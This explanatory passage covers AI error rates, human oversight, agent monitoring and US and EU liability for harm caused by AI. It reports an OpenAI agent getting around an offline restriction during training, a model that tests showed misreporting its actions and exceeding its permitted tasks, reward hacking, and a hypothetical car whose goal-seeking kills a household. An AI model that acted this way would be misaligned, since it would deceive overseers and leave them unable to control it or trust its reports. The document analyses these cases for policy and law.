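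Other studies have found that reviewers defer to machines. Lee and colleagues cite a 2012 review of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when people have the information to spot its error. They also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024), in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. Such deference would be especially damaging for abstention, which sends people the cases where the model is most often wrong. Alvi Choudhury's arrest in Southampton may be an example of it.

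Some evidence suggests that people can sometimes catch a model's errors. In a study of child welfare hotlines, workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the score displayed was incorrect, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But people can also override a model for bad reasons. After Kentucky introduced recommendations based on risk scores, judges overrode them to impose harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

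A bank can test its reviewers by mixing past cases with known outcomes and deliberately wrong scores into their usual work. If the reviewers accept most of the wrong scores, their approval adds little protection.

### Small error rates over long tasks

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right sounds reliable. But if a task takes 100 steps, each step must succeed, and the failures are independent, the chance of completing the task is:

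0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

To complete 90% of such tasks, the agent would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

In real tasks, agents can sometimes notice and repair mistakes. If the agent repaired half of its errors, it would complete about 61% of the tasks. A developer can also add checks. Suppose a program tests the work after every ten steps and lets the agent redo a failed block once. Each block succeeds on the first attempt 90.4% of the time and within two attempts 99.1% of the time, so the agent completes all ten blocks 91% of the time. This assumes that the check catches every failure and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but the GPT-5 results suggest that second attempts often fail for the same reason.

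METR measures the length of a task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. So a user who can accept failure half the time can give the model tasks more than five times as long as a user who needs it to succeed 80% of the time.

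If the model had a constant chance of failing per hour of work, the 50% horizon would be only about three times the 80% horizon, or roughly 9 hours. The actual gap is larger, possibly because some tasks are much harder for the model than others of the same length. The gap is weak evidence of this, though, because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and because the horizons come from a curve fitted to the results.

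METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would need many more tasks, and very short ones. METR makes about 1,000 runs, six per task, which implies about 170 tasks. Even if an agent never failed on 170 independent tasks, the rule of three would only put its failure rate below about 1.8%, which is too loose a bound to establish the 1% rate that a 99% horizon requires.

### Monitoring, fallbacks and corrections

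Testing misses some failures, so developers also need to catch them in use. Williams and colleagues repeat their measurements on real conversations after a release, which is how they found the error in their forecast of calculator hacking. In a statement that US Representative Ted Lieu's office reproduced, OpenAI said it monitors its model GPT-6 Astra for risky actions whenever it is used as an agent, including during training and testing.

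An alert helps only if someone acts on it in time. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline during training got around the restriction and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later. The software has to wait for approval before taking actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database. Requiring approval for everything would remove most of the benefit of an agent, so developers have to choose which actions are serious enough to need it.

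A fallback determines what happens when the usual procedure doesn't apply. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes agents that reuse decisions worked out from earlier conversations and fall back on a language model in unfamiliar situations. If 150 conversations in a row contain no new situation, the rule of three implies that fewer than 2% of future conversations will need the fallback. The paper notes that this estimate is only approximate if the developer checks after every conversation, and that the count must restart when the mix of tasks changes.

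People affected by a decision also need a way to report mistakes. The bank can investigate a complaint only if it has kept the applicant's data, the model version and the threshold. If it finds a mistake, it should also look for other applicants with the same problem. But complaints are a poor measure of the error rate, because many refused applicants never find out that the bank was wrong about them.

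### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also restrict a release or cancel it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and planned to limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

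Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user.

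OpenAI compared the new model's behaviour across many tests with its predecessor's and with OpenAI's own standard. It could do this without predicting which user the model would mislead or explaining why the model exceeded its instructions in a particular test. The new model was also less likely to slack off when a task became difficult, and Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

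The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. News reports didn't identify the evaluations, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was. The number of test runs would matter a great deal. If the old model misbehaved in 10 of 1,000 runs and the new one in 20 of 1,000, the difference could still be chance, since two equally safe models would typically differ by 5 or 6 failures. If they misbehaved in 30 and 60 of 3,000 runs, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

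## Who answers for an output nobody predicted?

When a trained model's output injures someone, usually nobody had predicted that particular output. But the developer usually expected some errors of that kind, because testing shows that they happen and often how frequently. Whether the victim gets compensated can depend on which of these facts a court considers.

### One death, described in different ways

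In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) imagines a hospital that lets an autonomous AI agent schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly gives a heart patient a low priority, and the patient dies.

Suppose the developer's tests had shown that the agent ranks one in 2,000 urgent cases too low, and that the hospital has 20,000 urgent cases a year (these numbers are invented). The developer should then have expected about ten such errors a year. The chance of a year without any is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. So the developer would have been almost certain that some urgent patients would be ranked too low, but unable to predict which ones.

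In the United States, the family could sue the developer for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, that it breached this duty by acting carelessly, that the breach caused the death, and that the link between the two was close enough, which lawyers call proximate cause. Foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person should have anticipated the harm, matters for duty, breach and proximate cause. The answer depends on how one describes the harm:

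| Description of the harm | Could the developer foresee it? |
|---|---|
| The agent ranks this patient too low because of an unusual interaction between its planning and the hospital's data | No |
| The agent ranks an urgent patient too low | Yes, about ten times a year |
| The agent malfunctions and someone gets hurt | Yes |

Judges decide whether there was a duty, and Abungu describes large differences between states. Oregon courts in effect presume one. Iowa and Nebraska courts also start from a presumption, but policy reasons can defeat it. New York courts look closely at the circumstances of each case. The developer could argue for the first description there, and if the judge accepted it, the case would end before reaching a jury.

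Juries usually decide the other two questions, breach and proximate cause, using broader tests. For breach, most courts don't require the exact injury to be foreseeable. Abungu repeats an example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but both are equally negligent because they created the same danger. For proximate cause, the jury asks whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. The second description would normally satisfy this test, although the developer could still argue that an unexpected chain of events led to the death.

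Abungu proposes that judges treat any personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (its pursuit of aims the developer didn't intend) as foreseeable at the duty stage. The family would then get a hearing in every state, but would still have to prove the rest of their case. He would not change the tests for breach and proximate cause because he thinks they treat both sides fairly. He bases this on the wording of the tests, so it is unclear how often juries would accept the narrow description.

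### What an error rate shows about care

A known error rate can help to prove carelessness. American courts often explain breach with a formula from the judge Learned Hand, which Kowert describes. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is its size.

Suppose one in 20 of the hospital agent's ranking errors kills a patient. Ten errors a year would cause half a death a year on average. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the expected loss is $5 million a year. A nurse who reviews the agent's rankings would cost $400,000 a year and catch 80% of the errors, preventing $4 million of that loss. By Hand's formula, it is negligent not to employ the nurse, whether or not anyone can predict which patient the agent will rank wrongly.

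If the agent instead made one such error in two million cases, the expected loss would be $5,000 a year. The nurse would prevent $4,000 of it at a cost of $400,000, so doing without her would be reasonable. The family of a patient who died from the error would probably get nothing, even though the error was just as hard to explain.

### Does learning break the chain of causation?

Some software keeps learning after its developer has sold it. Kowert reports an argument by the lawyer Matthew Scherer that what such a system learns could be a superseding cause, a later event so unforeseeable that it frees the original wrongdoer from liability. On this view, the experiences that shaped the system caused the harm, and the developer did not control them.

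A Kentucky case from 1910 shows how the doctrine works. A railway negligently spilled gasoline into a street, and a man set it on fire. The court held that the railway would be liable if he had ignited the gasoline by carelessly lighting a cigar, but not if he had done it on purpose. Courts have since become less willing to excuse defendants in this way, especially when the later event is the risk that made their conduct careless. Kowert quotes Judge Richard Posner's remark that a zoo can't let a tiger escape and then blame the tiger for mauling people.

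A company that sells software for its ability to learn from experience is more like the zoo than the railway. The argument also doesn't help the developer of the loan classifier, because the classifier stops learning before anyone uses it.

Kowert expects courts to divide the fault instead. A jury might assign 20% to the developer and 80% to the user. If the damages are $1 million, the developer pays $200,000 in some states. In states with joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $1 million from the developer, which must recover the rest from the user.

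*Benavides v. Tesla* fits this prediction. In 2019, a driver in Florida was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He was reaching for a dropped phone when the car ran through an intersection and hit two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon. Her family argued that Autopilot had a defective design and that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. In August 2025, a jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

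The jury gave the driver two-thirds of the fault but rejected the idea that his inattention freed Tesla from responsibility. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* is therefore only partly right that the jury found Tesla's attempt to blame the driver unconvincing. There are good reasons to hold Tesla partly responsible. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them and then taking over in an emergency, and a manufacturer can foresee that some drivers will stop paying attention without knowing which ones. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, though.

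### Victims whom nobody harmed carelessly

Many AI tools only make recommendations to a doctor or another professional. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that ordinary ideas of foreseeability cause little trouble here. If a diagnostic tool makes a mistake, the victim is a patient and the injury is what one would expect from a wrong diagnosis. He worries that the doctor often can't tell which recommendations are wrong.

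Selbst imagines a hospital that misdiagnoses 10% of its cancer screenings and could lower this to 5% with an AI tool. In 1,000 screenings, errors would fall from 100 to 50. He expects the 50 victims to be almost entirely different people from the original 100, because machines and doctors make different mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, only about five of the 50 would have been victims without the tool. The tool would then spare about 95 people and harm about 45 whom the doctors would have diagnosed correctly.

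Doctors acted reasonably in using the tool, since it halved the errors. If it relies on patterns that no person can see, they also acted reasonably in not noticing its mistake. The 45 new victims therefore have no claim for negligence, unless courts make doctors pay for every error, even when they were careful. Some of the earlier victims would have had no claim either, because a careful doctor can also be wrong. But a patient could at least ask whether a human doctor had missed something that a competent one would have seen.

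Selbst sees some ways for negligence law to adapt. Doctors can reasonably be expected to overrule a tool if the developer makes the tool's reasoning readable and the mistake is obvious to an expert. Staff can also learn how a tool tends to behave. He cites a study at Duke University's hospitals, where medical staff developed new expertise with a sepsis-detection system. Neither approach helps with errors that look like the tool's other recommendations.

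Victims who sue the manufacturer over a defective product may still lose. Suppose a tool misdiagnoses 8% of patients, and a court decides that an acceptable tool would misdiagnose 5%. For every eight victims of the defective tool, the acceptable tool would have had five. If nothing else distinguishes the eight, the chance that the defect caused a particular victim's injury is 3/8, or 37.5%. Civil courts usually require more than 50%, so all eight could lose. Under this reasoning, victims can win on statistics alone only if the defective tool's error rate is more than twice the acceptable rate.

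### Paying without fault

Selbst concludes that society will probably need a way to compensate victims without finding anyone at fault. One option is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Other options are broad insurance and the kind of approval before sale that drugs require.

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, opposes strict liability. He argues that strict liability is meant to make companies take precautions and choose how much risk to bear, but they can't do either if they can't foresee what their systems will do.

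This objection is weak when the company knows the error rate. The developer of the hospital agent can expect an average of half a death a year without knowing who will die, just as an insurer can expect fires without knowing which houses will burn down. The developer can include $5 million a year in the price, buy insurance or pay to reduce the error rate.

The objection is stronger for kinds of harm that nobody has seen before. Selbst discusses an example from the law professor Ryan Calo, in which a hybrid car has the goal of saving fuel. The car learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its engine overnight in the garage, and the carbon monoxide kills the household. The designers had expected crashes but not poisoning, and even the broader description of the harm, a driving accident, doesn't fit.

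Selbst considered this unrealistic for software with a single purpose. It is more plausible for today's agents, which can use many software tools and sometimes get around restrictions, as one did at OpenAI in September 2026. He also points out that, paradoxically, courts may treat a wider range of harms as foreseeable if people know that a system might do anything.

### Is opacity an excuse?

Bathaee also worries about legal tests that depend on what someone intended or why they acted. Suppose a bank's trading program learns to place orders that push prices up before it sells. US law on market manipulation often requires proof that someone intended to influence prices. The programmers may have told the program only to make money, and no email or memo shows a plan to manipulate the market. If a human trader had placed the orders, a court could look for such evidence or question the trader.

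He also rejects a general requirement that AI systems be transparent. He argues that it would raise costs for new companies and could in effect ban systems that nobody knows how to make transparent. He proposes a sliding scale instead. If a person makes the decision with some help from AI, the usual tests should mostly still work. If the system acts autonomously, liability should depend on how transparent it is, what limits its makers or users placed on it, and how carefully they monitored it. A court could then ask why the bank allowed the program to trade without limits, even if nobody could explain a particular order.

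Abungu thinks developers should not escape liability by pointing to opacity or unpredictability that results from their own choices. They choose complex networks because these are more accurate or can do more, and they choose to let agents act without approval.

Abungu considers three replies. The first is that opacity comes from the technology itself, such as unexpected behaviour in very complex systems. He answers that continuing to build such systems while ignoring known risks is still a choice. The second is that companies spend a lot on interpretability research, which he dismisses as an attempt to repair a problem they had treated as secondary. The third is that the whole industry uses these methods, but courts have long held that a common practice can still be careless.

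His argument is strongest when a readable model would have done the job, as it often would with loan records. Translation and general-purpose agents have no comparable decision tree or rule list, so the developer's real choice is whether to build and sell the system at all. That choice can still justify making the developer pay, since it profits from the system, but on grounds closer to strict liability than to carelessness.

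### The incentive not to look

People expect machines to make the same kinds of mistakes as humans. Rane mentions an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop and stocked it with tungsten cubes, which a person running a vending machine would be unlikely to do. Because ordinary users can't anticipate such behaviour, foreseeing harm depends mostly on the developers, who can test the system but who, Rane argues, currently have the least incentive to find out what harm it could cause.

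If courts considered only what a company knew, a company that never tested its product would be better off than one that did. Suppose two companies sell the same hospital agent. One tests it and records an error rate of 1 in 2,000. After a death, the family's lawyers can use that record to prove that the company knew of the danger. The other company never tests its agent and says that nobody could have known.

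Negligence also depends on what a company should have known, which reduces this advantage. But the family then has to show what proper testing would have revealed, and the company controls the model. Abungu notes that US courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct made it hard for the victim to get evidence. A court could apply the same principle to a company that didn't test.

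Rane proposes that courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people and that it shouldn't make decisions with a significant risk of harm. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing studies of the model's behaviour and having independent testers examine a representative sample of real uses. Testing would then help developers in court rather than create evidence against them.

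The sample matters because a model can do well on its own and badly with users. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites an experiment with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. People who used a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their normal sources, although the models did well when researchers tested them alone. Some users left out important details and others didn't follow good advice, problems a company would have missed if it had tested only the model.

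A developer that knows the agent's error rate has two further duties. It should warn the hospital that the agent ranks about one in 2,000 urgent patients too low, so that the hospital can decide whether to pay for the nurse. The developer should also monitor the agent after the sale. If the rate rises to one in 500, the old warning is wrong, and a developer that could easily have noticed the change will struggle to call the additional deaths unforeseeable.

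### What has a programmer accepted?

Civil courts mostly decide who pays. Criminal courts decide whether someone deserves punishment, so they usually need more than a careless mistake. The *Model Penal Code*, on which many US states have based their criminal laws, distinguishes four states of mind:

- Purpose: the person wants the result.
- Knowledge: the person is practically certain that the result will follow.
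- Recklessness: the person consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- Negligence: the person should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't.

Recklessness and criminal negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would act, which is a higher bar than Hand's formula sets.

Suppose a company's driverless cars cause one death per 100 million miles and drive a billion miles a year. The chief programmer can expect ten deaths a year, whereas human drivers would have caused 13 over the same distance.

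The programmer doesn't want anyone to die, but he is practically certain that someone will. Although this looks like knowledge, anyone who runs a large enough construction company or hospital has the same certainty, and criminal law doesn't generally treat them as killers. The programmer knows how many people will probably die, but not that any particular trip will kill someone.

The more important question is usually whether the risk was justifiable. The cars save three lives a year compared with human drivers, so there is a good case that the risk of deploying them was. But if a programmer finds a fault that causes half of the deaths, and a manager delays the repair for a year to meet a sales target, the manager has knowingly accepted about five avoidable deaths for a poor reason. That could well be reckless. A manager who never read the crash reports might be criminally negligent instead.

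Even then, a prosecutor has to link the decision to a particular death. If the fault causes half of the deaths and nothing distinguishes those from the rest, there is only a 50% chance that it caused any given death, which is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt. The car's records might solve this problem if, for instance, the fault affects only left turns at night.

German law also treats a killing as intentional if the killer didn't want the death but recognised it as possible and accepted it. Someone who seriously trusts that nobody will die has at most been negligent. The programmer of a large fleet can't honestly claim such trust, but German law recognises permitted risks, such as those of ordinary road traffic. Knowing an error rate therefore doesn't by itself amount to accepting a death in the criminal sense. Lawyers would have to ask whether society permits the risk and whether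 the programmer kept to the conditions on which it is permitted.

Prosecutors have found it easier to charge the person supervising the machine than the company that developed it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Rane writes that the system did not understand jaywalking. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the safety driver, whom they accused of watching a video on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

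Autonomous weapons raise the same problem. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) argues that such a weapon could destroy a village or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, in which case no one would be guilty of a war crime. She proposes making the state that uses the weapon liable for the harm, which would give victims a possible remedy. Her argument that no one would be guilty applies better to rare, unexpected failures than to known, frequent ones, because a commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it often mistakes civilians for soldiers could still be reckless.

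### European rules on liability

The European Union imposes liability without fault for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) covers software, including AI systems, and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state must implement it in national law.

Under the directive, the patient's family wouldn't need to show that the developer was careless or could have foreseen the error. They would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the death. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. A court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

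- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the death, the family only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The directive's introduction gives the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example. The developer can then try to prove the opposite.

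These rules make opacity less useful as a defence, but they don't turn every error into a defect. The family would still need to argue that one error in 2,000 is too many. If comparable agents make one in 10,000, the hospital would have had two errors a year instead of ten. Eight of the ten would be due to this agent's higher error rate, so a defect probably caused this death. If all comparable agents make one in 2,000, the argument is much harder.

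The directive allows manufacturers to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence. A developer whose own tests revealed the error rate could hardly use it. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective, which makes it hard to argue that learning breaks the chain of causation.

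The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so an applicant wrongly refused a loan can't use it against the maker of the loan classifier.

### European rules on accuracy and explanation

Such an applicant may at least be entitled to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in her case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), that EU data protection law entitles people in her position to an understandable account of how the system used their personal data to reach the result.

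Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that explaining how much different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. For the loan classifier, an adequate answer might be that the bank used the applicant's debt ratio and missed payment, and that without the missed payment the score would have fallen from 0.55 to 0.31.

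The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Mukundan and colleagues summarise its Articles 9 to 15 as covering risk management, testing, data quality, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its outputs. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the system's role.

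A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A bank therefore doesn't yet have to meet the accuracy and transparency requirements, but the court's ruling already applies.

### Can accuracy certify an explanation?

Suppose a bank meets all these requirements and tells an applicant, "Our model is accurate, and it shows that you are irresponsible with money." Mukundan and colleagues argue that the model's accuracy can't support the claim that the applicant is irresponsible, because the bank has records of payments and defaults but none of irresponsibility.

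They write o for everything the bank observes and z for a hidden trait or cause. Any theory about how the two are related gives a joint probability:

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

p(o) describes the records, and q(z | o) is the probability of each hidden trait given the records, under the theory. Summing p(o)q(z | o) over all values of z gives p(o), because the values of q(z | o) add up to 1. Every theory of this form therefore fits the records equally well, and more records of the same kind can't show which is right.

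Suppose 55 of 100 past borrowers with the same records defaulted. One theory is that 55 of them were irresponsible and 45 weren't. Another is that all 100 were equally responsible, and 55 had bad luck, such as losing a job. Both theories give a new applicant with the same record a 55% chance of default, so both would get the same score on any test of accuracy. But the right way to treat borrowers depends on which theory is true, since those who had bad luck might need only a few more months to pay.

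Accuracy can also hide a cause that the model leaves out. Suppose a university predicts students' grades from an admissions test. Each point on the test adds 0.5 to the grade, and each point of school quality adds 0.4. Students with one more test point also went to schools that were 0.5 points better on average. If the model doesn't include school quality, the slope for the test becomes:

0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7

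The prediction may be useful, but 0.2 of the slope comes from the school. A university that attributes the whole slope to ability would underestimate students from poor schools.

Mukundan and colleagues allow that models can detect some hidden properties. They mention a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Doctors have defined the disease clinically and can see its effects in the photographs, so there is a medical reason to think the model detects what it is supposed to detect. High accuracy is good evidence in this case because doctors can also explain what the labels mean.

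Under one proposal, an institution would write a "Validity Case" for each important claim, stating the claim, the evidence for it and the limits of its use. If the evidence failed, the institution would have to narrow the claim, find better evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions it affected. The burden of proof should be on the institution, since an applicant can't be expected to prove that they lack a hidden trait.

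Their argument applies to explanations of people and the world, but is weaker against explanations of a model's computation. A regulator who wants both accuracy and explanation can check the bank's accuracy on past borrowers and run the model without the missed payment to see whether the score falls to 0.31. Neither check can show whether the applicant is irresponsible. A rule that requires "an explanation" without specifying which kind would let the bank pass both checks and still tell the applicant something it has no evidence for.
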